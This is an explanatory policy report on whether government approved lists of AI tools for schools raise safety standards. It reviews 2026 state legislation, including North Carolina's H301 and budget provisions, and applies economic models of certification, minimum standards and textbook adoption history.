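# Government approved lists and the market for AI products: do they raise safety standards?

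## What an approved list is and how one works

An approved list is a public register of products or vendors that have passed a review, kept or recognised by a government. Public buyers such as school districts consult it before buying, and in some places they may buy only what is on it. Several American states have long kept such lists for school textbooks, and federal agencies keep them for security products and health software. In 2026 state legislatures began to write them into law for AI tools in schools. MultiState (2026), a firm that tracks state legislation, counted 134 bills on AI in education across 31 states by March of that year. A Vermont bill would have required a state agency to publish a list of products, and two Maryland bills provided for university-supported certification of AI tools.

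At best, such a list could create safety competition, in which vendors win sales by being safer rather than cheaper or more capable. It could also protect the firms that got onto it early, or reward good paperwork. The outcome depends largely on how a government builds the list, and the 2026 texts differ on that.

### North Carolina's AI-tool list

Section 4 of North Carolina House Bill 301, *Social Media & AI Safety* (2026), gives four tasks to the Department of Public Instruction, the state's school agency. The department must write a framework of criteria for evaluating educational tools that run on generative AI (software that produces text, images or other content on request). It must publish a list of the tools "reviewed" under that framework. It must set up procurement guidance, qualified vendor lists (lists of sellers an agency has screened in advance) and other mechanisms that encourage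 schools to adopt reviewed tools. It must also publish a separate list of every AI tool in use in the state's public schools.

The bill stalled after the Senate passed it unanimously on 10 June 2026, a vote reported in Kingdollar's *NC ban on ‘addictive’ social media for children under 14* (2026), whose title refers to the other half of the bill. On 23 June the House voted 111 to 0 against accepting the Senate's version, according to the North Carolina General Assembly's *House Roll Call Vote Transcript for Roll Call #723* (2026). The bill went to a conference committee the next day, and in August H301 was still on the General Assembly's list of *Bills in conference committee* (2026).

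The AI-tool provisions became law anyway, as part of the state budget. North Carolina's legislators often add stalled measures to the budget, and Bass (2026), in *Education bills that stalled in committee reappear in new budget*, counted at least seven education measures revived this way in 2026. The provisions, which had also appeared in a separate Senate bill (UNC School of Government, *Bill Summary for S 864 (2025-2026)*), are now in section 7.39 of the budget act, in force since 1 July 2026. That section lists all four tasks (North Carolina General Assembly, *S257*, 2026). The *2026 State Budget and Legislative Update* (2026), a briefing for charter school leaders, records the $34.4 billion budget as enacted.

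Section 4 refers to tools that have been "reviewed", but nothing in it requires a tool to pass. This makes the list a public review list, meaning a published list of products that somebody has reviewed, which may or may not show whether they passed or affect what schools may buy. Schools are to be encouraged to adopt tools "that have been reviewed", so, read literally, a tool that did badly qualifies as fully as one that did well. The department can close this gap by writing a pass mark into its framework or by publishing its findings beside each product's name. If it does neither, the commercial advantage will go to the companies whose tools are reviewed first.

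H301's timing rules are also weak. The department must update the framework at least every two years, but the bill sets no schedule for updating individual listings. Suppose the department reviews and lists a tutoring chatbot in 2027, then revises its criteria in 2029. The bill would not require the department to remove the chatbot or review it again, even if the vendor had replaced the underlying model several times since the first review. The bill also sets a deadline of 31 December 2026 for a model AI policy for schools, but no deadline for the framework or the list.

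The framework must cover at least student data privacy, security and transparency, alignment with the state's course of study, and accessibility. It does not have to cover the accuracy of a chatbot's answers or what the chatbot might tell a distressed child. The department can add both, because the requirements are only a minimum. Until it does, a vendor that spends money on either will gain nothing from the list.

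In two other sections of the same budget, the North Carolina General Assembly named specific products without having them reviewed first. One creates a programme under which schools may contract with MagicSchool, Inc. for an application that helps teachers plan lessons and helps pupils in grades six to twelve understand them. The other funds contracts with Khan Academy for its application Khanmigo, for the same grades, and each participating school body must evaluate the application before renewing for another year. Both firms gained a state-backed route to customers through the same act that ordered the framework, before the department could have reviewed anything under it.

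### The model policy, Idaho and Vermont

North Carolina's H301 is probably based on section 7 of *Guardrails for AI-Powered Educational Tools in K-12 Schools*, a model policy that the education advocacy group ExcelinEd published in February 2026. Both texts call for "criteria and guiding considerations", put the framework on a two-year cycle, and provide for mechanisms to "support and incentivize the adoption" of reviewed tools. They differ in small but important ways. H301 uses "shall" in its provision on setting up vendor lists, while the model policy wrote that a department "may" do so. H301 also lacks the words "and updated" from ExcelinEd's phrase "publicly available and updated list".

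The larger difference is that Section 4 of North Carolina's H301 adopts the model policy's list but none of the minimum requirements that Sections 3 to 5 of the policy set for the purchase, approval and continued use of a tool. Under those requirements, vendors may not train AI models on students' personally identifiable information. They must keep auditable records of students' conversations with chatbots and report material safety or privacy incidents to the state and the affected district within 72 hours. Before deployment, and every year after it, they must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a documented evaluation of a system's purpose, data, accuracy and fairness. They must also build in safeguards against manipulative engagement and against emotional relationships between tool and student.

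Neither text addresses whether the tools teach anything. In Section 6 of the model policy, headed "Educational Efficacy", ExcelinEd wrote only one sentence, saying that it had left the section blank on purpose. By October 2026 the group had replaced it with a model policy on student-facing digital tools in general, which ExcelinEd's *Preparing Our Schools* (2026) calls "just a first step".

Idaho's statute is much shorter. The Idaho Legislature's *Procurement and technology requirements* (2026) requires any generative AI product that a district or charter school buys to comply with privacy law. Vendors must disclose whether a product uses machine learning, predictive analytics or generative AI, and must give assurances about data protection, algorithmic transparency and responsible use. The state education department "may establish a list of approved generative AI tools" or develop model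 procurement guidelines. Unlike North Carolina's wording, "approved" implies that a product has passed a review, but the section sets no criteria for approval and does not require districts to follow the list. Any list the department makes on those terms will be advisory, meaning that it only recommends products, whereas a mandatory list limits what public buyers may purchase.

Vermont first proposed the most extensive scheme but enacted the least extensive, a registry of educational technology providers. The Vermont Legislature's *H.650* (2026), as introduced in January, would have required every provider to register each year, pay $100, file its current privacy policy and name which of its products the Secretary of State had certified. The version the House passed would have required providers to attest that each product met state design rules and privacy law, and required the Agency of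 Education to review the products. The Senate then dropped certification and added a two-year moratorium on AI chatbots in schools, but the moratorium was also dropped by the end of the session, according to the law firm DRM's *Data Privacy, Technology and AI*. The legislature folded the registry into H.211, a bill on data brokers, with effect from 1 July 2026. Providers must disclose their products, privacy policies, school customers and compliance with student privacy law. These disclosures are useful to a school with someone to read them, but a place on the registry doesn't show that anyone checked the product.

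### The working parts of a list

Every approved list has the same sequence of parts, whether or not the legislature wrote them all down. The first part is the criteria, which determine what vendors will compete over. A criterion can require a result, such as a low error rate; a feature, such as a switch that lets teachers turn the AI off; or a document. Documents are the easiest for reviewers to check and for vendors to supply without changing the product. ExcelinEd's policy has all three types of criteria, but for accuracy, bias and errors it requires only that vendors define metrics and monitor them, without setting a level they must reach.

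When products simply pass or fail, the level they must reach is the threshold. The list gives a vendor just below the threshold a strong reason to improve, but gives no such reason to a vendor already above it. Products are therefore likely to cluster at or just above the threshold, which is called bunching.

Next, either the vendor applies or the agency chooses which products to review. Section 4 of H301 does not specify which. The choice affects what a buyer can infer from a product's absence, since the product may have failed, may be awaiting review, or may come from a firm that never applied. Applying also costs money, including a fixed cost of approval that does not depend on how much the vendor sells. Vermont's proposed $100 fee was trivial. ExcelinEd's requirement is a heavier burden, especially for a start-up with three school customers. Vendors must hold SOC 2 certification, which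 involves an outside audit of a company's data controls, or provide equivalent evidence.

The next step is a review by the certifier, the body that grants the listing. The certifier can be a state agency or a university, as in the Maryland bills. School districts can also do some of the work. For example, the Utah State Board of Education's draft *Model Instructional Technology and Artificial Intelligence Policy* includes templates for reviewing tools and for publishing the approved ones. The depth of the review matters more than who does it. A certifier may test the product, read the vendor's documents, or accept a signed statement like the one the Vermont House wanted. A signed statement gives the buyer someone to hold responsible if it proves false, but no independent information about how the product behaves.

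A published list may give only product names, or it may also include the version reviewed, the date of the review, the findings, and the products that failed. A buyer who has the date and version number can at least see that an entry is old.

The listing must then affect purchasing, or vendors have little reason to seek it. North Carolina's law falls between a mandatory list and an advisory one. Section 4 doesn't forbid any purchase, but qualified vendor lists and incentives can make unlisted tools so much harder to buy that few schools will bother.

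The last two steps are re-review and removal. Re-review is a new review of a listed product, either after a set time or after the product changes. A fixed interval may be enough for a textbook, but an AI vendor can change the model behind a product overnight, so a list of AI tools also needs a rule about which changes require re-review and a way for the certifier to learn of them. The state would learn of such changes through ExcelinEd's 72-hour incident reports, but no clause connects those reports to the list. Removal requires a power to delist, a standard of proof and some provision for schools in mid-contract. H301, the model policy and the Idaho statute all lack a removal rule. Without one, an agency will find it awkward to remove a tool that thousands of pupils use, and vendors probably know that.

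### Licences, standards, ratings and bans

Licences and technical standards resemble approved lists but affect the market differently. A company needs a licence to sell a product at all, whereas even a mandatory list binds only public buyers, so a tutoring app that fails a state's review can still be sold to parents. A technical standard sets out what a product or a company must do. One example is ISO/IEC 42001, which ExcelinEd's policy mentions as optional evidence of AI risk management. A list may take its criteria from a standard, but somebody still has to decide whether a given product meets them.

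A rating grades products on a scale that separates excellent products from barely adequate ones. This gives vendors of adequate products a reason to keep improving them, which a pass mark does not. A certification mark shows that a product or firm met the criteria of the mark's owner, usually a private body. Vendors can use the mark in any market, public or private, and the certifier often depends on fees from the firms it judges.

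Unlike an approved list, a ban list allows everything except what is on it. Bans can also cover whole categories. New York City Public Schools' *A Note from Chancellor Samuels* announced a moratorium for 2026–27 on student-facing generative AI through grade 8, with limited use in high schools and exceptions for assistive technology in the plans of students with disabilities. Such a ban protects children from bad products without anyone having to test them. But it applies to all vendors, however careful they are, so no firm can get into those classrooms by making a safer tool while the ban lasts.

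### Why buyers want lists, and what critics fear

School districts want lists because they cannot test the products themselves. The Federation of American Scientists' *Prioritize Student Safety in K-12 Education By Establishing AI Procurement Guardrails* points out that many districts cannot evaluate vendors' claims of efficacy, or negotiate contracts that protect them against bias, privacy breaches and lock-in to one supplier. A central review spares each district from repeating the same work. It can also help vendors if one approval replaces a separate questionnaire for each customer. The idea met little resistance among North Carolina legislators. Taylor and Denning (2026) reported in *Putting guardrails on AI in education. Bipartisan support for NC legislation* that Senator Dana Jones called the provisions of H301 "common sense guardrails".

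The main objection is that a list that begins as advice becomes a system of permissions. In *NC bill blurs AI policy, social media rules*, Donna King supported the bill's AI literacy aims but complained of a "labyrinth of procurement requirements, frameworks, and state review processes". King did not want the new training requirement to become a "de facto permission structure". She argued that the state should offer resources and best practices and let districts, charter schools, teachers and parents adapt without central approval.

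This worry is overstated on the text alone, since nothing in section 4 stops a school from buying an unlisted tool. It has some merit in practice, because an official who buys an unlisted tool and then suffers a data breach has to explain the choice without being able to point to the state's list. Cautious officials could therefore make an advisory list close to mandatory without any change in the law. But if the state publishes only best practices instead, districts that could not judge a vendor's claims will still be unable to.

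### Four possible results

An approved list can change a market in four ways, and each would leave different traces in the evidence.

An approved list is meant to raise standards by making the products that schools use safer, either because the worst products lose customers or because vendors improve theirs to win sales. Proof that this has happened would be a measured improvement in the products, or in outcomes for the people who use them, beyond what would have happened without the list. A long list of approved products doesn't prove it, because all of them might have met the criteria before the list existed.

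Entrenchment is a lasting advantage that a list gives to established vendors over new ones. It shows up as fewer new firms, a growing share of sales for early entrants and, in time, higher prices. Some concentration is harmless if the firms that leave were the dangerous ones, so a count of vendors should be read alongside a measure of quality.

In checklist compliance, vendors meet the written criteria without improving the quality those criteria are meant to measure. Many products scoring at or just above the passing threshold may be a sign of this, but vendors who make real improvements only up to the minimum produce the same pattern. An evaluator can distinguish the two only by measuring the product in a way the vendor did not prepare for.

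An approved list loses information when a listing no longer matches the product on sale, or when it shows only that a product passed and hides differences buyers would want to know about. This can leave a school worse off than having no list at all, if staff who would once have asked the vendor hard questions now only check that the product is listed.

One list can have several of these effects at once. A demanding privacy audit may push the most careless vendors out of schools, but it may also keep out a careful newcomer, because the audit costs the same however much a firm sells.

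## What economic theory predicts

Economists had explained all four results long before anyone drew up a list of AI tools. Their models assume that buyers cannot see quality, but predict different effects when a government sets a minimum standard. An invented example makes the differences easier to follow.

In a made-up example, four companies sell AI tutoring tools to schools. Each point of safety, on a scale of 0 to 100, is worth 10 cents per student per year to a school and costs the company 7 cents to supply, perhaps because a second model has to check every answer before a child sees it.

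| Vendor | Safety score | Value to a school, per student | Cost to the vendor, per student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ash | 20 | $2.00 | $1.40 |
| Birch | 45 | $4.50 | $3.15 |
| Cedar | 65 | $6.50 | $4.55 |
| Dogwood | 85 | $8.50 | $5.95 |

If schools could see the scores, all four tools would sell at a profit, because each is worth more than it costs.

### How hidden quality drives out good products

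Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, showed why good products may not sell when buyers can't see quality. In the paper's example, owners of used cars know how good their cars are but buyers don't, so every car has the same price. Akerlof assumed that quality is spread evenly between 0 and 2, and that a car of quality x is worth x to its owner and 1.5x to a buyer. At any price p, only owners whose cars are worth less than p will sell. The average quality on offer is therefore p/2, which is worth only three-quarters of p to a buyer. Nobody buys at that price, and lowering it only makes the owners of the best remaining cars withdraw them. No cars are sold, even though every one is worth more to a buyer than to its owner.

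The invented market shrinks in the same way, but it doesn't vanish. Schools that cannot tell the tools apart will pay for the average score, 53.75, or about $5.38 a student. Dogwood spends $5.95 a student, so it pulls out. The average score of the other three is 43.3, so schools now pay $4.33, and Cedar pulls out too. Ash and Birch remain, with an average score of 32.5 and a price of $3.25, which covers both firms' costs. A real software company in Dogwood's position would probably stay and switch off the second model instead, but schools would lose the safe product either way.

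Akerlof traced the problem to the fact that a seller who improves a product raises the average quality, and the whole group shares the reward. Guarantees, brand names, restaurant chains and licences help by tying the reward to the seller who earned it. Akerlof also warned that private institutions of this kind tend to concentrate power, which has its own bad effects.

Akerlof assumes that sellers know the quality of their own goods, which may not hold for AI. A vendor may have little idea how its chatbot handles a rare but dangerous conversation. Akerlof noted that trade goes ahead normally when buyers and sellers share the same uncertain estimate of quality. Good tools would then not disappear from the market, but vendors would still earn nothing for safety that neither side can see. A review would have to uncover new facts through testing, and having vendors report what they already know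 on a form would add little.

### What a minimum standard can repair

Leland (1979), in *Quacks, Lemons and Licensing*, asked whether a government can repair such a market by excluding everything below a minimum quality, L. The blog Healthcare Economist works through the model using doctors. Quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1. A seller of quality q stays only if the price covers R(q), the value of what the seller gives up by staying, which rises with q. The best seller still in the market has quality q*. Without a standard, there are q* sellers with average quality q*/2. With one, there are q* − L sellers with average quality (q* + L)/2. The market settles where the price buyers will pay, given that number of sellers and average quality, equals R(q*).

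A minimum standard raises average quality, so buyers pay more and better sellers return to the market. It also removes sellers whom some buyers would have been glad to use. Leland showed that when buyers cannot judge quality at all, the first small increase in the minimum standard always does more good than harm. Further increases may or may not help, and if the standard is too high, the harm from lost supply outweighs the benefit of higher quality. Standards help most where buyers care a lot about quality, where demand falls little as prices rise, and where extra quality is cheap to provide.

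In the example of the invented vendors, a low threshold can bring back two good products by excluding one bad one. Suppose schools may buy only tools that score at least 30, and no vendor changes its product. Only Ash is excluded. The other three tools average 65, so schools pay $6.50, which covers even Dogwood's costs. A threshold of 60 also excludes Birch and leaves two tools. A threshold of 80 leaves only Dogwood, and a threshold of 90 leaves schools with nothing to buy.

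Leland added that an industry which sets its own standard will probably set it too high. Established firms gain when a rule shuts out their rivals. If a state asks its current vendors to help write the criteria, they will probably suggest demanding ones, especially ones they already meet.

In a working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission, Metzger challenged the assumption that better sellers need a higher price to stay in the market. If better sellers give up less by staying, quality is not generally undersupplied and licensing is not always worthwhile. This could well apply to AI. A large company that has already made its general-purpose model safe for other customers can sell it to schools at a lower price than a small firm with a worse product needs to stay in business. The case for an approved list is weaker in such a market, because the safest vendor would stay without one.

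### When a standard lifts the best products too

Ronnen's *Minimum Quality Standards, Fixed Costs, and Competition* (1991) lets firms choose their quality, which Leland's model does not, and finds that a minimum standard can improve the best products as well as the worst. Higher quality requires a larger fixed cost in this model, and firms compete on price once they have chosen their quality. They want their products to differ because similar products compete mainly on price. When a standard forces the maker of the worst product to improve it, the maker of the best product improves its own to restore some of the difference. It cannot restore all of it, so prices fall relative to quality and more people buy. Ronnen thought the case for a minimum standard was especially strong for safety products, which benefit people other than the buyer.

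With a threshold of 60, Birch would improve from 45 to 60, and Dogwood might respond by going from 85 to 90. That would be the kind of safety competition the lists' supporters hope for.

Other economists have tested how far the result depends on Ronnen's assumptions. In *Strategic Quality Choice with Minimum Quality Standards*, Lutz, Lyon and Maxwell found the same pattern with two firms. Both improve their products and cut their prices, and welfare rises while the industry's profits fall. But in *Minimum Quality Standards under Cournot Competition*, Valletti (2000) found that a mildly restrictive standard lowers total welfare when firms compete by choosing how much to produce instead of what to charge. In *Minimum quality standards with more than two firms under Cournot competition*, Pezzino (2006) kept that form of competition but added a third firm, and found that a standard raised average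 quality, in contrast to earlier work on price competition.

Software vendors can usually take on another district without building anything new, so price competition is probably the better description of their market, which favours Ronnen's prediction. But buyers must also be able to see how far a product exceeds the minimum, and that condition is harder to meet. If schools can't see Dogwood's lead, Dogwood gains nothing from it.

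### Why products gather at the threshold

If a list publishes only names, schools can't see that lead. Suppose the list is mandatory and the threshold is 60. Ash would have to rebuild its product from scratch and can't afford to, so it leaves the school market. Birch improves to 60, which raises its costs to $4.20 a student. The three listed tools now average 70, and schools pay $7.00 for any of them.

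Dogwood earns $1.05 a student at that price. If it lets its score fall to 60, it saves $1.75 a student. Schools eventually notice that listed tools have got worse on average and cut the price they will pay to $6.17, but Dogwood still earns $1.97 a student. Cedar then finds that it also earns more at 60. All three end up exactly at the threshold, with a price of $6.00 and a margin of $1.80. Economists have measured this kind of bunching among appliances with the Energy Star label.

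Whether this list has raised standards depends on which products were on the market before it. If Cedar and Dogwood had already been driven out because schools could not judge quality, the average score has risen from 32.5 to 60. If those two had kept their customers through reputation, the average has risen only from 53.75 to 60, and schools have lost their two best products.

A real company like Dogwood has reasons not to let its safety standards slip. It may also sell to parents who read reviews, it may fear a lawsuit, or it may have already paid for safety features that cost little to keep running. It will therefore rarely remove safety features. More often it will decide not to fund the next round of safety work, which is harder to detect because its score stays at 85 while the models and the risks change. Vendors who cannot predict their score exactly will aim a few points above 60,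 so scores will cluster less tightly around 60.

If the scores are published, each extra point brings in 10 cents and costs 7, so Dogwood has no reason to lower its score and Birch has a reason to go beyond 60. The vendors keep improving until the next point costs more than schools will pay for it.

### Why a certifier may publish only a pass

Many certifiers keep scores private, which is odd if scores work so much better. *Information revelation and certification intermediaries* (Lizzeri, 1999) offers an explanation based on profit. In its model, sellers know their own quality, and a certifier with no competitors chooses both its fee and what to reveal. In a range of settings, the certifier earns the most by revealing only whether quality is above some minimum.

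The invented vendors show why. Suppose they are the same size, have already built their products and have no running costs. A certifier offers a mark to any tool that scores at least 20, so all four qualify. Schools can't use the mark to tell the four tools apart, so they pay the average of $5.38 a student for a marked tool. They assume an unmarked tool is as bad as Ash and pay only $2.00. Each vendor will therefore pay up to $3.38 a student to avoid being the only one without the mark, and the certifier collects $13.50 from the four. If it published exact scores instead, its most profitable single fee would be $2.50, which only Birch, Cedar and Dogwood would pay, for a total of $7.50.

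Lizzeri showed that competition between certifiers can lead to full disclosure. Even a weak certifier may be better than none. In *Strategic Certification and Provision of Quality*, Albano and Lizzeri (2001) modelled a seller who chooses a product's quality. They found that a certifier raises quality, though not to the level the seller would choose if buyers could fully observe it.

This argument applies fully to a private certifier that the state recognises and the vendors pay, but only weakly to a state education department, which does not maximise its fees.

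Sellers can also weaken the test. In DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2019), *Test Design and Minimum Standards*, a seller privately picks a test, sees the result and decides whether to show it. Tests sometimes produce no usable result, so a seller who failed can pretend that this happened. Sellers therefore tend to choose simple pass/fail tests that are too easy. Prices would follow quality more closely if a regulator raised the threshold, because a product that barely passes an easy test is closer in quality to the products that failed than to the best ones that passed. ExcelinEd's model policy leaves some room for sellers to choose an easy test, because it accepts equivalent evidence in place of a SOC 2 audit and a vendor will submit whichever document was easiest to get.

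This is compatible with Leland's prediction that an industry will set its standards too high, because a vendor choosing a test for itself wants one it will pass, while established vendors writing a rule for the whole market want one that keeps rivals out. Both incentives can shape the same list, which may then have strict entry requirements but let firms that can afford the paperwork choose undemanding tests as evidence.

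One good argument for pass marks applies even when the certifier cares only about informing buyers. Harbaugh and Rasmusen (2014) pointed out in *Coarse Grades* that mediocre sellers avoid a voluntary review that will publish their exact scores. Suppose quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1 and applying costs c. If every seller below 2c stays out, buyers assume that an unreviewed seller has the average quality of that group, which is c. A seller of quality 2c would then gain only c by applying, just enough to cover the cost, and sellers below 2c would gain less, so they stay out. A pass mark lets middling sellers share the reputation of better ones, so more of them apply. In this example, a pass mark at 0.5 leaves buyers with smaller errors than exact scores do once c exceeds about 0.31.

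Harbaugh and Rasmusen got an even better result with an "honors scheme", which gives most successful applicants a plain pass and publishes exact scores only at the top. When quality is spread evenly, the average squared error is a quarter of what it is with exact scores. Real labels fit their argument. Among 174 voluntary environmental labels in OECD countries, they found only five with exact or finely graded results, while all five mandatory labels had them.

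However, the sellers in these models cannot improve their products, and encouraging improvement is the main reason to publish scores on a list of AI tools. A state also doesn't have to rely on sellers to volunteer for review. It can choose which tools to review, or make review a condition of sale to schools, and it then has little reason to withhold the scores.

### Tiers, and whether to name the failures

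*Fear of Rejection?* (Farhi, Lerner and Tirole, 2013) studies markets with a demanding certifier and an easier one. Sellers do not know whether their product is high quality, low quality or unusable. The demanding certifier passes only high-quality products, and the easier one passes anything usable. A seller can try the demanding certifier first and, if rejected, apply to the easier one after a delay. When many sellers do this, buyers take the easier certifier's mark as a sign of an earlier rejection. That stigma gives other sellers a reason to try the demanding certifier first too.

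No seller wants its rejections made public, so certifiers competing for sellers keep them secret. A powerful top certifier also benefits from secrecy, because hidden rejections make the lower mark look worse and its own mark more attractive.

In this model, forcing certifiers to publish failures never hurts sellers as a group, because fewer of them risk trying for the top mark and the lower one loses its stigma. But it can leave buyers less informed, because sellers of both high-quality and low-quality products apply directly for the lower mark and their products look the same. When Farhi and colleagues let sellers choose how much to invest in quality, publishing failures could also reduce that investment, since a seller who doesn't plan to try for the top mark doesn't need a top product.

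Suppose a state requires a score of 60 for a plain listing and 80 for a distinction, and the makers of two products, Cedar and Dogwood, are unsure how their products will score. If the state publishes the name of every product that tries for the distinction and misses it, both makers may apply only for the plain listing, and schools won't learn that Dogwood is better.

This is a reason to be careful about naming products that miss an upper tier, but a much weaker reason to hide products that fail a basic safety review. In the model, a product needs some certificate to reach the market, so a rejected one can't harm anybody, whereas a tool that fails a state's review can stay on sale. Farhi and colleagues also accepted that the case for publication is stronger when buyers are naive, and a small district with no technical staff may not think to ask why a tool is missing from the list.

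### Work that the review does not measure

The argument so far assumes that the safety score captures everything that matters. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) considered what happens when it doesn't, using the example of paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expect teachers to work harder, while opponents expect them to drop curiosity, creative thinking and good writing in favour of the narrow skills in the test.

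In the simplest version, a worker divides effort between task 1, which the employer can measure, and task 2, which the employer cannot. If the worker is indifferent to risk, the best rate of reward for the measured task is:

B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂ / C₂₂)

B₁ and B₂ are the values of a little more effort on tasks 1 and 2. C₁₂ measures how much harder effort on one task makes extra effort on the other, and C₂₂ measures how quickly extra effort on task 2 gets harder as the worker does more of it. When the tasks compete for the same hours, C₁₂ is positive and the reward should be smaller, or even negative if the unmeasured task is valuable enough. When work on one task makes the other easier, C₁₂ is negative and the reward should be larger.

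Holmstrom and Milgrom also described an extreme case. A homeowner hires a builder and can measure whether the job finishes on time, but not how much care the builder takes. The builder will do a certain amount of work without a bonus and doesn't mind how it is divided between speed and care. A job done with no care is worthless. With any bonus for punctuality, the builder would put all their effort into finishing on time, so the best contract contains no bonus.

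Suppose Birch raises its score from 45 to 60 by moving four engineers to access controls. They had been working on how the tool responds to distressed children, which the review does not cover. The state would record a gain of 15 points even though the tool may have become more dangerous. North Carolina's framework could have this effect if the department covers only the topics the law requires.

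In practice, a vendor is unlikely to neglect every unmeasured risk, because it would soon face angry parents and perhaps a court. Work on one task can also help with another. For example, the conversation records that an auditor demands can show engineers where the chatbot gives bad answers. But the theory implies that graded scores have a drawback. They keep rewarding measured work above the threshold, which can draw effort away from unmeasured risks. A state that publishes scores therefore has to measure more of what matters. Otherwise, vendors will stop bunching at the threshold but focus even more on the checklist.

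### What approval costs a small vendor

The size of a vendor has not mattered yet, because every cost in the example rises with the number of students. But suppose approval costs $400,000 in audits, documents and staff time, whatever the vendor's sales. Birch and Dogwood each serve 2 million students, and Cedar is a newcomer with 30,000. Approval then costs Birch and Dogwood $0.20 per student, while Cedar's cost is $13.33 per student, more than twice the $6.00 that schools pay for a listed tool.

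Cedar leaves the market, although its product was above the threshold before the list existed. With a margin of $1.80 a student, a vendor needs about 222,000 students to recover the $400,000 cost of review in one year, or about 74,000 if the listing lasts for three. Under a mandatory list, a newcomer cannot win those students in public schools until it has completed a review it cannot afford. This is how a list entrenches established vendors even if the officials who run it do not want to favour anyone. The $400,000 figure is invented, and the records of approved security and voting technology give a better idea of real costs.

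A subsidy can solve much of the problem. If the state pays 90% of the bill, Cedar pays $40,000, or $1.33 a student, which leaves it a margin of 47 cents. The state pays $360,000 for each review, so 50 applicants would cost it $18 million. The low price will also attract vendors whose tools have little chance of passing, which lengthens the queue. A short automated test before the full review would screen out many of these tools. States could also accept each other's reviews, which would spread one $400,000 bill over more students at no cost to taxpayers.

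*Regulating quality by regulating quantity* proposes a more radical policy: capping an established firm's output instead of imposing a minimum standard. In its model, a newcomer must spend money it can't recover to enter the established firm's market. The regulator does better with the cap because it protects the newcomer from price competition and makes investing in quality worthwhile. For schools, this might mean limiting the share of a state's contracts that one vendor can hold. Some schools then could not buy the tool they preferred, even if it was the safest, so a subsidy looks like the better first step.

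### How a listing goes out of date

The analysis so far assumes that vendors don't change their products after review. Suppose instead that each vendor updates its tool every month, and each update has a 3% chance of undoing a property that the review confirmed, such as a refusal to give advice on self-harm. The chance that the property survives 24 updates is 0.97^24, or about 48%. After two years, more than half the listings would be wrong about that property, even if every review was perfect and no vendor meant any harm.

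The result depends heavily on the assumed 3% risk per update. At 1%, about 79% of listings would still hold after two years, and at 10% only about 8% would. The calculation also assumes that each update carries the same independent risk and that no later update accidentally repairs the damage.

A vendor that knows its tool won't be reviewed again for two years can also deliberately cut safeguards after passing, to save money. Schools can't tell which listed tools kept their safeguards, so those tools will sell for the same price as the ones that dropped them. The problem Akerlof described therefore also arises among listed tools. Schools that know how old the reviews are will pay less for all listed tools, including the good ones, and others will trust these tools too much.

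More frequent reviews would make the list more accurate but cost vendors more. With a full review every year, about 83% of listings would be accurate on average, compared with 70% if reviews were two years apart. A full review after every update would keep nearly all listings accurate, but 24 reviews at $400,000 each would cost a vendor $9.6 million over two years. That is $4.80 a student for Dogwood and $320 for Cedar, so this rule would also do the most to entrench large vendors.

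A cheaper check can avoid most of this conflict. Suppose an automated test of the reviewed properties costs $10,000 per update and catches 90% of failures, and the vendor fixes whatever it catches. The chance of an unnoticed failure falls to 0.3% per update, and about 93% of listings are still accurate after two years. The tests cost Cedar $4 per student per year, which is still too much without a subsidy, and cost Dogwood 6 cents.

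Any charge on updates also gives vendors a reason to make fewer of them. Some of the updates they postpone will be security fixes, so a rule that requires re-review needs an exception that lets vendors release urgent fixes first and have them tested afterwards.

### What data could refute

The most useful evidence concerns products that were already above the threshold when a list began. Ronnen's model predicts that their makers will improve them, while a list that shows only names gives those makers a reason to let quality fall. Both arguments predict that products that started below the threshold will improve or leave the market, so data on those products cannot show which argument is right.

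| Source of the prediction | What should happen | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Akerlof | Before a list exists, safer tools earn no higher price and lose ground | Safer tools already sold at a premium |
| Leland | A low threshold brings good vendors back; thresholds written by the industry are too strict | Good vendors stay away, or industry thresholds are no stricter than independent ones |
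| Ronnen | Tools that already passed get better, and prices fall relative to quality | Those tools stay the same or get worse |
| Bunching under a names-only list | Scores gather at the threshold and spread out once the certifier publishes them | Scores keep the same spread under both rules |
| Lizzeri | A certifier without rivals publishes little more than a pass, and competition can bring more detail | Certifiers without rivals choose to publish full results |
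| Farhi and colleagues | Fewer vendors try for the top tier once failures become public | Applications to the top tier hold steady |
| Holmstrom and Milgrom | Unmeasured safety falls where it competes with measured work for staff | Surprise tests show both kinds improving together |
| Fixed cost of approval | Small vendors leave, even safe ones, and a subsidy brings them back | Small and large vendors leave at the same rate |
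| Decay of information | Listed tools fail repeat tests more often as updates accumulate | The failure rate does not rise with the number of updates |

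## How US states came to approve textbooks, and what it did to publishing

American states have approved school textbooks for well over a century, long enough to test several of these predictions. At the peak in the 1920s, 25 of the 48 states chose or listed textbooks statewide. Historians and education researchers have recorded in detail how publishers behaved when their sales depended on a list. It is harder to know what would have happened without the lists, because publishers sold much the same books in every state.

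### Why states began to approve textbooks

In the early public schools, children brought whatever books their family owned or the local shop stocked, according to *Value of State Textbook Adoptions Is Debatable* (1934), an article reprinted from *The Nation's Schools*, a magazine for school administrators. School boards responded by prescribing one set of books for everybody. From the mid-nineteenth century, the power to choose books moved from the district to the county and often to the state (Watt, *Research on the Textbook Selection Process in the United States of America*, 2009).

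Supporters of state adoption argued that families who moved had to buy new books, and that the poorest families moved most. They also said that prices varied widely from town to town, and that local board members could not judge a textbook and faced pressure from publishers' agents. A single set of books, they argued, would also make it easier to run one course of study for a whole state, especially when many teachers had little training.

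Southern states also wanted to control what textbooks said. After the Civil War, former Confederate states distrusted Northern publishers and set up reviews to keep hostile books out of their schools. Publishers responded by printing separate editions for the South and the North, according to the Fordham Institute's report *The Mad, Mad World of Textbook Adoption* (2004), in which the journalist David Whitman argues for abolishing state textbook adoption.

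The laws were mostly about money. In 1985 the researchers Tulley and Farr read the statutes of the 22 states that then had adoption systems. Watt reports that they found nine types of rule about costs and publishers' contracts, but no statement of purpose and no provision for identifying books that met a standard of quality. Twelve states did list selection criteria of some kind. Officials and publishers interviewed for a companion study named high quality as one of nine aims, along with low prices and uniformity.

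Textbook prices fell as state adoption spread, but they also fell in states that had no approved list. Michigan and Illinois, for example, left the choice of books to local boards but made publishers guarantee that their prices were the lowest quoted anywhere. A state could therefore get lower prices, the main financial benefit of a list, without having one.

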